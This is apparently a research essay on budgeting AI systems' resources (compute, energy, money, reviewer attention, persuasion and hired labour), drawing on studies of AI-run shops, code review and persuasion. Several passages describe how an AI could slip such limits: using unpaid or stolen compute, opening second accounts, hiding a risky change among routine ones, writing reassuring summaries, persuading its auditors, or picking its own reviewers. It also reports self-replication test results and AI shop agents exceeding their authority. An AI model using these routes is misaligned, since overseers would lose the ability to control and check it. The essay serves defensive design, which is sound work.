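A cap on FLOP loosens only as algorithms improve, but an energy cap also loosens as chips become more energy-efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and these hardware gains continue, effective compute per joule grows by a factor of 5.4 every year. Keeping the ten-megajoule limit equally strict would require cutting it to about 2,200 joules after five years, enough to run an H100 for three seconds.

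### Energy the meter misses

The energy balance holds only for what happens inside the boundary. Takahashi and Hayashi give an example in which a block of blank memory arrives from outside. Copying a pattern into blank memory destroys no information, so in principle a machine can do it with almost no heat. But blanking the memory used energy earlier, outside the boundary. They conclude that the boundary has to include such prepared resources before anyone can compare a machine's energy use with Landauer's limit.

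The energy left out of the budget is trivial for blank memory, since erasing a terabyte at Landauer's limit takes about 2 × 10^−8 joules, but it is enormous for a trained model. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s uses about 17.5 million megajoules in the chips alone, and none of this is counted when the trained AI starts its task with a ten-megajoule budget. The same omission is smaller for human experts, since a brain uses about 19,000 megajoules in its first thirty years.

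Hiring people raises the same problem. If their food counts toward the budget, feeding one person for a day exhausts it. If their food doesn't count, the AI could employ a thousand people without using any of the budget, provided it could pay or persuade them.

Harm per joule also has no useful upper bound. A burning match gives off about a kilojoule and can start a forest fire. A 100-billion-parameter model running on H100s, at the text-generation speed assumed earlier, also uses about a kilojoule to write a 500-word message, so ten megajoules would cover more than ten thousand messages. An auditor who accounted for every joule would still not know what readers did after reading them.

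### Where an energy cap works

Physical work differs from computation because much of it requires a minimum amount of energy that existing machines already approach. Ten megajoules will boil away about four litres of water. Even with perfect efficiency, it would put only about 300 grams into low orbit. An aluminium smelter uses roughly twice the theoretical minimum, so better engineering could at most halve its consumption, whereas a chip could become millions of times more efficient. It would make sense to meter motors and furnaces separately from computers, since an energy cap would limit what they can do for much longer.

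Energy also limits how far an AI-driven industrial boom could go. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) starts from world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules) and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate r. The time to reach a given ceiling is then

t = k / r,

where k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by today's demand. For the point at which waste heat becomes the limit, k is about 10, which corresponds to 22,000 times today's demand. At the historical growth rate of 1% a year, that point is ten centuries away. At 15% a year, it is 67 years away.

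No economy has kept up 15% growth for anywhere near that long, so the date illustrates compounding and is not a forecast. The ceiling is far too high to protect anyone, because the heat would do severe damage long before demand reached it. But waste heat makes a worldwide energy budget meaningful for industry. A cap near today's demand would rule out a thousandfold expansion of mining and manufacturing, however clever the system planning it.

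### What an outside observer can see

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824, slightly more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. These figures are estimates of capacity, not measurements of consumption, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At full capacity, New Carlisle would use ten megajoules in about a hundredth of a second.

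Outsiders estimate such figures mainly from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff search satellite images for fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

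Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a site can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. They assume about one kilowatt per H100, less than Teague and colleagues do. The last column below adds the time each site would need for a 10^25 FLOP run at the speed assumed earlier.

| Power | H100s | Visible signs | Days for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 29 |
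| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 290 |
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 2,900 |

Sites of 10 megawatts and above are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. The threshold rests on a single test, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may do better. A determined state could also hide more, and they do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

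Electricity records help identify larger data centres, because their load stays high and steady day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some refrigerated buildings have a similar load, and a site that draws 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI sites from other data centres. According to Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, detailed power measurements might reveal whether a site is developing AI or running finished models. An observer outside the site would not normally have these measurements. Construction is often easier to spot than operation. Teague and colleagues found this even for data centres on the seabed,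 where the cable-laying ships would be more conspicuous than the warmed water.

Monitoring energy use can therefore expose a project that needs ten thousand chips in one place, but it could easily miss a thousand chips running 10,000 copies of an existing model. Training may also fall below the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in three years a hundred chips could match a training run that takes 10^25 FLOP today, while drawing no more power than a mid-size business.

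## Money as the unit of account

Joules and FLOP each measure one kind of input, whereas money covers anything with a price. A single dollar budget can limit spending on chips, electricity, steel, software licences and plumbing work. Prices also include costs from earlier in the supply chain. What an AI pays for a tonne of aluminium helps cover the smelter's electricity, the miners' wages and the ship's fuel, so the budget limits all three even if it doesn't list them.

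A single budget in money also allows trade-offs that the separate thresholds of Steunebrink and colleagues rule out. With $1,000 to spend on anything, a system can rent fewer chips and pay an engineer instead. The designer doesn't have to guess the right mix in advance, but the system can spend the whole sum on whichever purchase most helps a harmful plan.

### What the accounts leave out

A record of payments leaves out any compute the AI gets for free. Suppose a university researcher lets it use 100 idle H100s for a 48-hour weekend. Renting those chips at the earlier rate of $2.95 per chip per hour would cost $14,160, but the AI's accounts would show no cost. They would also show no cost if the AI had guessed the researcher's password and used the chips without permission.

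soreff's list deals with part of this problem because it refers to an item's market value, not to the price paid. A budget could charge the AI the market price for borrowed and stolen goods as well as bought ones. Somebody would have to notice the theft, though, and many useful things have no price to look up. No shop sells a customer's trust or a developer's unreleased model.

Even an accurate price can understate a loss, because a market price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers while everyone else keeps theirs. A town's entire stock of insulin might cost $20,000, but an AI that bought all of it could kill people before the next delivery arrived.

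Harm to bystanders, such as the neighbours of the factory that used up a river's clean water, creates a similar gap. Governments sometimes correct this kind of harm, which economists call an externality, with a tax, and a budget could likewise charge an AI for the damage it causes. That might work for common kinds of pollution, which people have studied for decades, but nobody would know what to charge for a completely new plan.

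### Gross and net limits

Gross spending is the total of all payments, and net spending is payments minus receipts. The difference hardly matters unless the AI can earn money, in which case it matters a great deal.

Suppose an AI starts with $1,000 and a net limit of $1,000. Every Monday it spends all its money on stock, and by Friday it has sold everything for 10% more than it paid.

| Weeks of trading | Highest net spending so far | Money held | Gross spending |
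|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $2,594 | $15,937 |
| 26 | $1,000 | $11,918 | $109,182 |
| 52 | $1,000 | $142,043 | $1,410,429 |

A prepaid account limits only net spending if the AI's earnings flow back into it. The balance equals the starting money plus receipts minus payments, so as long as it stays at or above zero, payments minus receipts cannot exceed the starting money. With a $1,000 limit, for example, an AI whose net spending climbs back to exactly $1,000 every Monday and never goes higher can pay out $1.4 million in a year without a breach.

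Real experiments have used this kind of limit. In 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*, including "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, later gave another AI $100,000 to run a store in the same city. Reports of that budget differ. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes an instruction to spend less than $100,000 while turning a profit, which sounds like a limit on gross spending. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes an instruction to turn the money into a profitable business, which would allow unlimited spending as long as sales paid for it.

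A lifetime gross limit closes the loophole but makes ordinary trade nearly impossible. The trader in the table would have used up its whole budget on the first Monday. A weekly gross limit is more practical because it allows the business to continue but stops it from growing beyond a fixed size.

### Limits on earning, holding and borrowing

A spending limit alone would let the AI build up a large balance. An AI with $142,000 in the bank could spend it all in an afternoon if the limit failed or somebody raised it, and even before then it could influence people by promising to pay them. A cap of $2,000 on its money and goods would take effect in the trader's eighth week. If the owner collected everything above that amount, the AI could never spend more than $2,000 a week from its own funds.

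If the accounts treat a loan as a receipt, borrowing $50,000 lowers net spending by $50,000 and lets the AI spend that much more. This could happen in practice, since the AI that manages Andon Labs' store applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

An AI's promises can also commit its owner to far more than the AI has spent. The store's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, totals $270,000, nearly three times the AI's budget. Andon Labs signed the lease, but an AI with the power to sign one like it could commit its owner to the full amount while paying only the first month's rent.

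A contract can even carry a liability with no fixed upper limit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the office shop's second phase, describes an employee who asked the AI to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. The AI was ready to agree to 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds, and to pay the difference if the market price rose above that. If the market price reached $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540, but no money would have left its account until January. Another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that American law bans trading in onion futures. A budget meant to cover such deals would have to count the most each contract could cost.

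### How falling prices loosen a dollar limit

A dollar limit loosens as token prices fall, and they began falling long before 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the price of a million input tokens at $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, and the newer model is also far more capable.

The amount of AI output that a dollar buys can change overnight. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models it released together in July 2026, at $6 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut this price by 80% on 30 July. An AI with a $1,000 budget could have bought 167 million of Luna's output tokens before the cut and 833 million after it. OpenAI credited part of the saving to a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol,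 which had found ways to make the underlying computation more efficient, so an AI's own work can increase what a fixed dollar budget buys.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the cheapest tier of models now matches the leading models from one quarter earlier on most tests of professional work and agentic tasks.

Average prices have fallen much less than these examples suggest. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a benchmark-based scale of ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers gained because new models were more capable at similar prices. With ability held constant, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of this total fall came in two months when strong, cheap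 models entered the market, and the ability-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

### The price of a completed task

Token prices are an unreliable guide to the cost of finished work. If a new model costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens to solve a problem, the solution costs 50% more.

Researchers disagree about how fast this cost is falling. The rate of 5 to 10 times a year in *The Price of Progress* applies only to the cheapest models at each level of performance, and the fall across all models was noticeably slower. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, puts the fall at 47% a quarter, or about 13 times a year. They counted the tokens each model used on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade,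 nem as baterias*, an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025 could correctly answer about 81% of a set of doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. One version of the index rose by about a third a year, another more than doubled, and another fell by more than a third, and the intervals were too wide to rule out a rise or a fall. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in an earlier version of the paper. The main weakness is that the data contained only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so it cannot test their estimate.

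The two studies also measure different prices. Zhu follows prices across the market, including models that are poor value. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Most companies don't do this, but an AI trying to get the most from a fixed budget might, so their faster rate is more relevant for a safety limit. It may still overstate progress on real work, because developers can tune models for well-known benchmarks.

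The table shows how far a $1,000 limit would loosen in three years if prices kept falling at a constant rate.

| Fall in price | What $1,000 would buy after three years, at today's prices | An equally strict limit by then |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | $4,600 | $217 |
| 5-fold a year | $125,000 | $8 |
| 10-fold a year | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| 13-fold a year | $2,200,000 | $0.46 |

Costs are unlikely to keep falling at a constant rate. Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short and uneven record. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later, which is still a nearly fivefold drop per year.

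The hardest tasks that AI can do have become more expensive, mainly because they have become longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as human workers on tasks of a length that the models complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. At that ratio, $1,000 spent on AI would cover an attempt at work that would cost about $33,000 if people did it, but the same $1,000 would buy no more of a plumber's time than before. A dollar limit therefore loosens mostly for plans that consist of thinking and writing, and much less for plans that need human labour or materials such as steel.

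### What agents have earned so far

Real AI shopkeepers have not come close to the steady 10% a week that the trader in the earlier example earned. In the first phase of Anthropic's experiment, the AI lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the AI better tools, including a web browser and a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also told the AI to research costs before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The AI was still easy to fool. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters later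 persuaded a vending agent to give away its entire stock.

Larger businesses have done worse. Andon Labs' San Francisco store has an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude and is unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders set up the store to find out what such a system can and cannot handle, not to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, hired staff and paid decorators. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur. Rent for those months comes to $30,000, so if Luna pays it from its account, the expensive premises explain almost half the loss.

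A café in Stockholm managed by an agent based on Google's Gemini had similar trouble. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent started with $21,000 and within about a month had spent more than $16,000 and taken only $5,700 in sales. It obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs, which ran this experiment too, attributed repeated orders to the model's limited memory.

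AI models do much better at running simulated shops. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of a vending business, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into more than $5,000 over 350 simulated days, according to the website Rude Vulture. A profit of $4,500 would rent one H100 for about 64 days. The contrast with the real stores suggests that much of the difficulty lies in dealing with stubborn, forgetful or dishonest people.

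These results make runaway reinvestment look unlikely for the agents tested, at least in honest retail. They are weak evidence about the future, because one round of newer models and better tools turned Anthropic's shop from losses to mostly profitable weeks. A shop is also a slow way for an AI to make money, because it has to buy and deliver each item it sells, whereas a program can be sold to a thousand customers for little more than the cost of writing it once.

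The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked more directly at whether agents can buy compute. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, divide self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, installing it on new machines and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model the institute tried, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, which contained 86 tasks in total. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in only nine groups. Models could rent machines from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

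Passing separate tests is easier than completing the whole chain. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. But an agent that fails may be able to try again, and it needs to succeed only once to start running a copy that nobody is paying for or watching.

### How payment systems limit an agent

The simplest control is to give the AI no way to pay. In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, the AI could browse suppliers' websites, but a person had to check and make each purchase. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which told the first AI that every financial decision needed Seymour's approval. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Both AIs ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots,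 so the second one added little protection.

Other systems let an agent pay without a person present. Stripe, a payments company, offers tokens that an agent can use only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and before an expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a buyer sign a digital mandate in advance that sets a maximum price and other conditions. Both companies announced these systems in September 2025. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes controls for agents that buy AI services. The AgentGuard software stops an agent once its spending crosses a threshold, and the payment provider ATXP refuses further requests when the agent's wallet is empty.

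Limits like these work better against an agent that overspends by accident, as in the 63 incidents Khan has catalogued, than against one that tries to evade them. An empty wallet stops an agent only if the agent has no other source of money. It might open a second account, or ask a customer to pay a supplier directly. Identity checks make a second account harder to open, so it matters that the institute found models struggled with them, and the later rise in success rates is a concern.

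Sub-agents can also exceed a shared limit if they check the balance at the same time. Suppose ten sub-agents share a wallet of $50, and each checks the balance before spending $20. If all ten check at once, each finds $50, and together they try to spend $200. In Khan's tests, a spending counter with this flaw went over its limit in all 30 runs, while a counter that let only one sub-agent at a time update the balance never did.

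A limit also works best when the price is known before the purchase, but the price of an AI model's answer depends on its length, which is not known in advance. Khan's program therefore reserves a high estimate for each request and refuses any request that might exceed the limit. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so an agent may have to stop while it can still afford several more answers. Even this margin can be too small for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on answer length does not cover. The program also relies on the provider to report the cost of each answer correctly.

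Restricting where an agent can spend money gives some protection that a limit on the amount can't. With $500 and a free choice of sellers, an agent could rent an H100 for about 169 hours at the hourly price used earlier. If it could pay only a stationery supplier, it could not rent the chip directly, however much money it earned.

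## Human attention as the unit of account

A spending limit covers the wages an AI pays, but an AI can also use people's time without paying for it, as when supervisors check its work or strangers read its messages. A budget for human attention therefore has to specify whose attention counts.

| Whose attention | Unit | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who check the AI's work | Reviewer minutes | Whether they understood the work or just approved it |
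| People the AI tries to influence | People reached, or minutes of conversation | How much power they have, and whom they tell afterwards |
| People who work for the AI | Hours worked | What the work achieves |

Limits on influence and human labour, like limits on electricity, restrict what an AI can do, while a limit on supervisors' attention restricts what people can find out about the AI.

### Why saving supervisors' time can backfire

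Designers have good reason to want an AI that wastes less of its supervisors' time. But if they subtract a point from its score for every minute a supervisor spends on its work, they also give it a reason to avoid checks, because the penalty rewards all ways of saving time equally. The AI could make fewer mistakes and explain itself clearly, but it could also ask fewer questions, hide a risky change among forty routine ones, or write a reassuring summary that nobody thinks to question.

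A hard cap on supervisors' time has the same flaw. Adding a limit on another resource can never raise H, the worst harm that a budget allows, provided that somebody enforces the limits. But enforcement takes supervisors' time. If an AI may take up only one hour of review a month, it can break its other limits for the rest of the month with nobody watching.

The alternative is to limit the AI's actions to what the available reviewers can check:

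output per month ≤ reviewer hours per month × amount one reviewer can check in an hour.

Under this rule, the AI slows down when reviewers are busy or ill, instead of carrying on unchecked. Its work also has to wait for approval before taking effect. Otherwise, the AI could flood the reviewers with trivial changes and slip a harmful one past them. The AI can still gain by making its work look quicker to check than it is, so somebody else has to decide how long a proper check takes.

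### A worked example

Software companies already check work in roughly this way. A developer or an AI agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and somebody else reviews it before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, after most had adopted AI tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

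Suppose a team of ten developers matches those figures and every pull request is of median size. Suppose also that two reviewers can each spare 20 hours a month and that a careful review covers 200 lines an hour.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 212 | 443 |
| Lines to review | 7,420 | 27,023 |
| Hours needed | 37 | 135 |
| Share that 40 hours can cover | 100% | 30% |

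In early 2025, the two reviewers could read everything with nearly three hours to spare. To keep to the rule in April 2026, the team would have to find five more reviewers or cut its output to 8,000 lines a month, barely more than it wrote before. The original two could also read everything at 676 lines an hour instead of 200. They would spend the same number of minutes as they would reading carefully, so minutes alone are a poor measure of supervision.

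Another option is to check a random sample. If reviewers check a share f of the changes, and each check has a probability d of catching a harmful one, then the chance that k harmful changes all get through is

(1 − f × d)^k.

If reviewers check a random 30% of changes and catch every harmful one they check, a single harmful change gets through 70% of the time, but ten all get through less than 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch an AI that misbehaves often, but an irreversible act, such as deleting a hospital's records, needs a check every time.

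### When reviewers can't keep up

The company that He and colleagues studied did not limit its output to what its reviewers could read. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not cap spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. From early 2025 levels, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

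The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with human review comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. After accounting for the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with human comments rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled.

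Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and the usual measures of quality did not get much worse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were not unusually likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. Some of the lost human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well enough.

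These results are weak evidence about deliberate harm, because developers reverse a change after they notice a problem, and a well-hidden flaw would not show up in the figures. He and his colleagues also warn that the measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Their company was unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may not have produced as much extra code to review.

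Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", people who run many AI agents, the rate dropped below 30%, or to 40% when the same active projects were compared throughout. But humans reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

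In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than those written by people, but those from four of the five agents studied attracted more comments. Reviewers still read AI code, but the amount they can read grows much more slowly than the amount AI can write.

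### Approving without looking

Supervisors may also approve things they haven't properly read. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless.

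A controlled test gives better evidence. An outside firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. And Anthropic published the results to support a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automated check.

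That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review of routine commands therefore added almost nothing, and it left less attention for anything important. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on.

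The formula in the worked example treats every hour of checking as equally good, but because of the decline during a session, a reviewer's fiftieth decision may be much worse than the first. A sensible limit based on review capacity would therefore cap the number of approvals each person has to give and reserve them for decisions that people actually consider. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some users who rejected a plan may have wanted a different approach, but they had at least looked at the plan. A safe plan can still contain a dangerous command, so somebody or something has to check both plans and commands.

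### Persuading people

When an AI tries to influence people, their attention is a resource that a budget can limit. How much that limit helps depends on what the AI can achieve with a few minutes of someone's time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.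 The debaters chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

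The 95% intervals for the AI's lead all exclude zero, and no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control chat, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

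These results are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but they don't refute it, because the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and many people are glad to help a children's charity. Persuading an operator to open a dam's gates would be much harder.

### Would a cap on conversations have helped?

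A cap on minutes would not have removed the AI's lead, because the AI wrote far more per minute. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over six replies, the median number in these conversations, the AI would write about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test shorter conversations, so a five-minute limit might have weakened the AI, but it would probably have hurt a slow-typing human more.

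Hackenburg and colleagues tested limits on speed and length. When they held the AI to about 51 words a reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. A budget for persuasion should therefore count words or claims as well as minutes. Even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater and changed people's views by nearly 10 points, about 70% of its effect without the limits.

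The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So a limit on minutes alone would reward an AI for making as many claims as possible, true or not.

A cap on conversations works better against mass persuasion. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal and talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it, so an AI limited to 1,000 conversations could win over about 480 opponents. That is far too few to swing most national elections directly. In the donation experiment, the same cap would have limited the extra money to £213.

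The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. To keep opinions changed, an AI would need to talk to people repeatedly, and a cap on conversations would restrict that too. The cap would do little against a request that takes effect immediately, such as one for a password.

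Counting conversations also leaves out anything people pass on. An AI could use one conversation to persuade a newspaper columnist, whose readers would never appear in the count. A public post is a single message that may reach millions, so a budget would have to count readers instead of messages. But attention is scarce. The participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot.

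Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals might influence the people who audit it. If a reviewer spends an hour discussing a change with the AI that wrote it, that hour counts as supervision, but it also gives the AI time to persuade the reviewer. Reviewers would be safer reading the change itself and running their own tests.

### Hiring people

An AI that can't move objects or enter buildings can pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and hold the payment in escrow until the work is done. The site claims to have more than 787,000 profiles of people available for hire.

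It is unclear how often AI agents use the site. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings about two weeks after the launch and found that 99 had been posted through channels built for software. People can use those channels too, and an AI can post through the ordinary website, so the number of AI employers could be lower or higher. All 99 listings were labeled "human", so workers could not reliably tell whom they were working for.

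Later figures suggest that agents still post only a minority of listings. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, quotes the founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that most listings come from people who run or use agents. It also reports a count by Iman YeckehZaare, an MIT researcher, in which 676 of 779 listings had the label "human" and 72 had an agent or bot label. Nobody can verify these labels from public data. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had offered the money.

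Listings labelled as coming from agents seem to involve more physical work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit of 981 listings, found that 75.0% of agent-labelled listings required physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55.3% of human-labelled ones. The comparison is exploratory, and the labels are unverified.

Andon Labs' businesses provide clearer examples of AI systems hiring people. Within five minutes of starting work, Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco store, had written a job description and posted it on several websites, according to a company blog post quoted in The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. It then held interviews and hired two people. SFist reports that it did not tell them at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at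 the company's café found a barista in much the same way.

Luna has also fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

Two full-time employees provide about 80 hours of work a week, but Andon Labs formally employs and pays both of them, so a budget that counted only the AI's own employees would record no hours. The budget would have to include everyone who acts on the AI's instructions, including contractors and people who help for free. Contractors, such as the decorators Luna found, may charge by the job and never report their hours. If the budget left out unpaid help, an AI that had used up its hours could ask for favours.

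Hours are a crude measure of what hired people can do. A cap of ten hours would let an AI hire one person for a long day or forty people for 15 minutes each. At the median price of $25 per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar found, soreff's $1,000 would pay for all forty. Each might do something harmless, such as collecting a parcel, without knowing what the others were doing. Limiting the number of people as well as their hours would make such plans harder, as would requiring someone other than the AI to approve each job. The number of jobs would then have to stay within what supervisors have time to check.

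An AI could try to get around that limit by hiring more reviewers. It would then be choosing and paying the people who check its work, so its owner has to appoint the reviewers.

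## Writing a budget into an AI's task or goal

After deciding what to count, such as dollars, joules, FLOP or reviewers' hours, an owner still has to turn the number into an instruction. The wording matters because a capable system may follow the instruction exactly and still defeat its purpose. A designer can forbid spending above a limit, subtract points for every unit used, or release the budget in stages. The designer may also be able to choose a goal that needs few resources.

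### A cap on average spending

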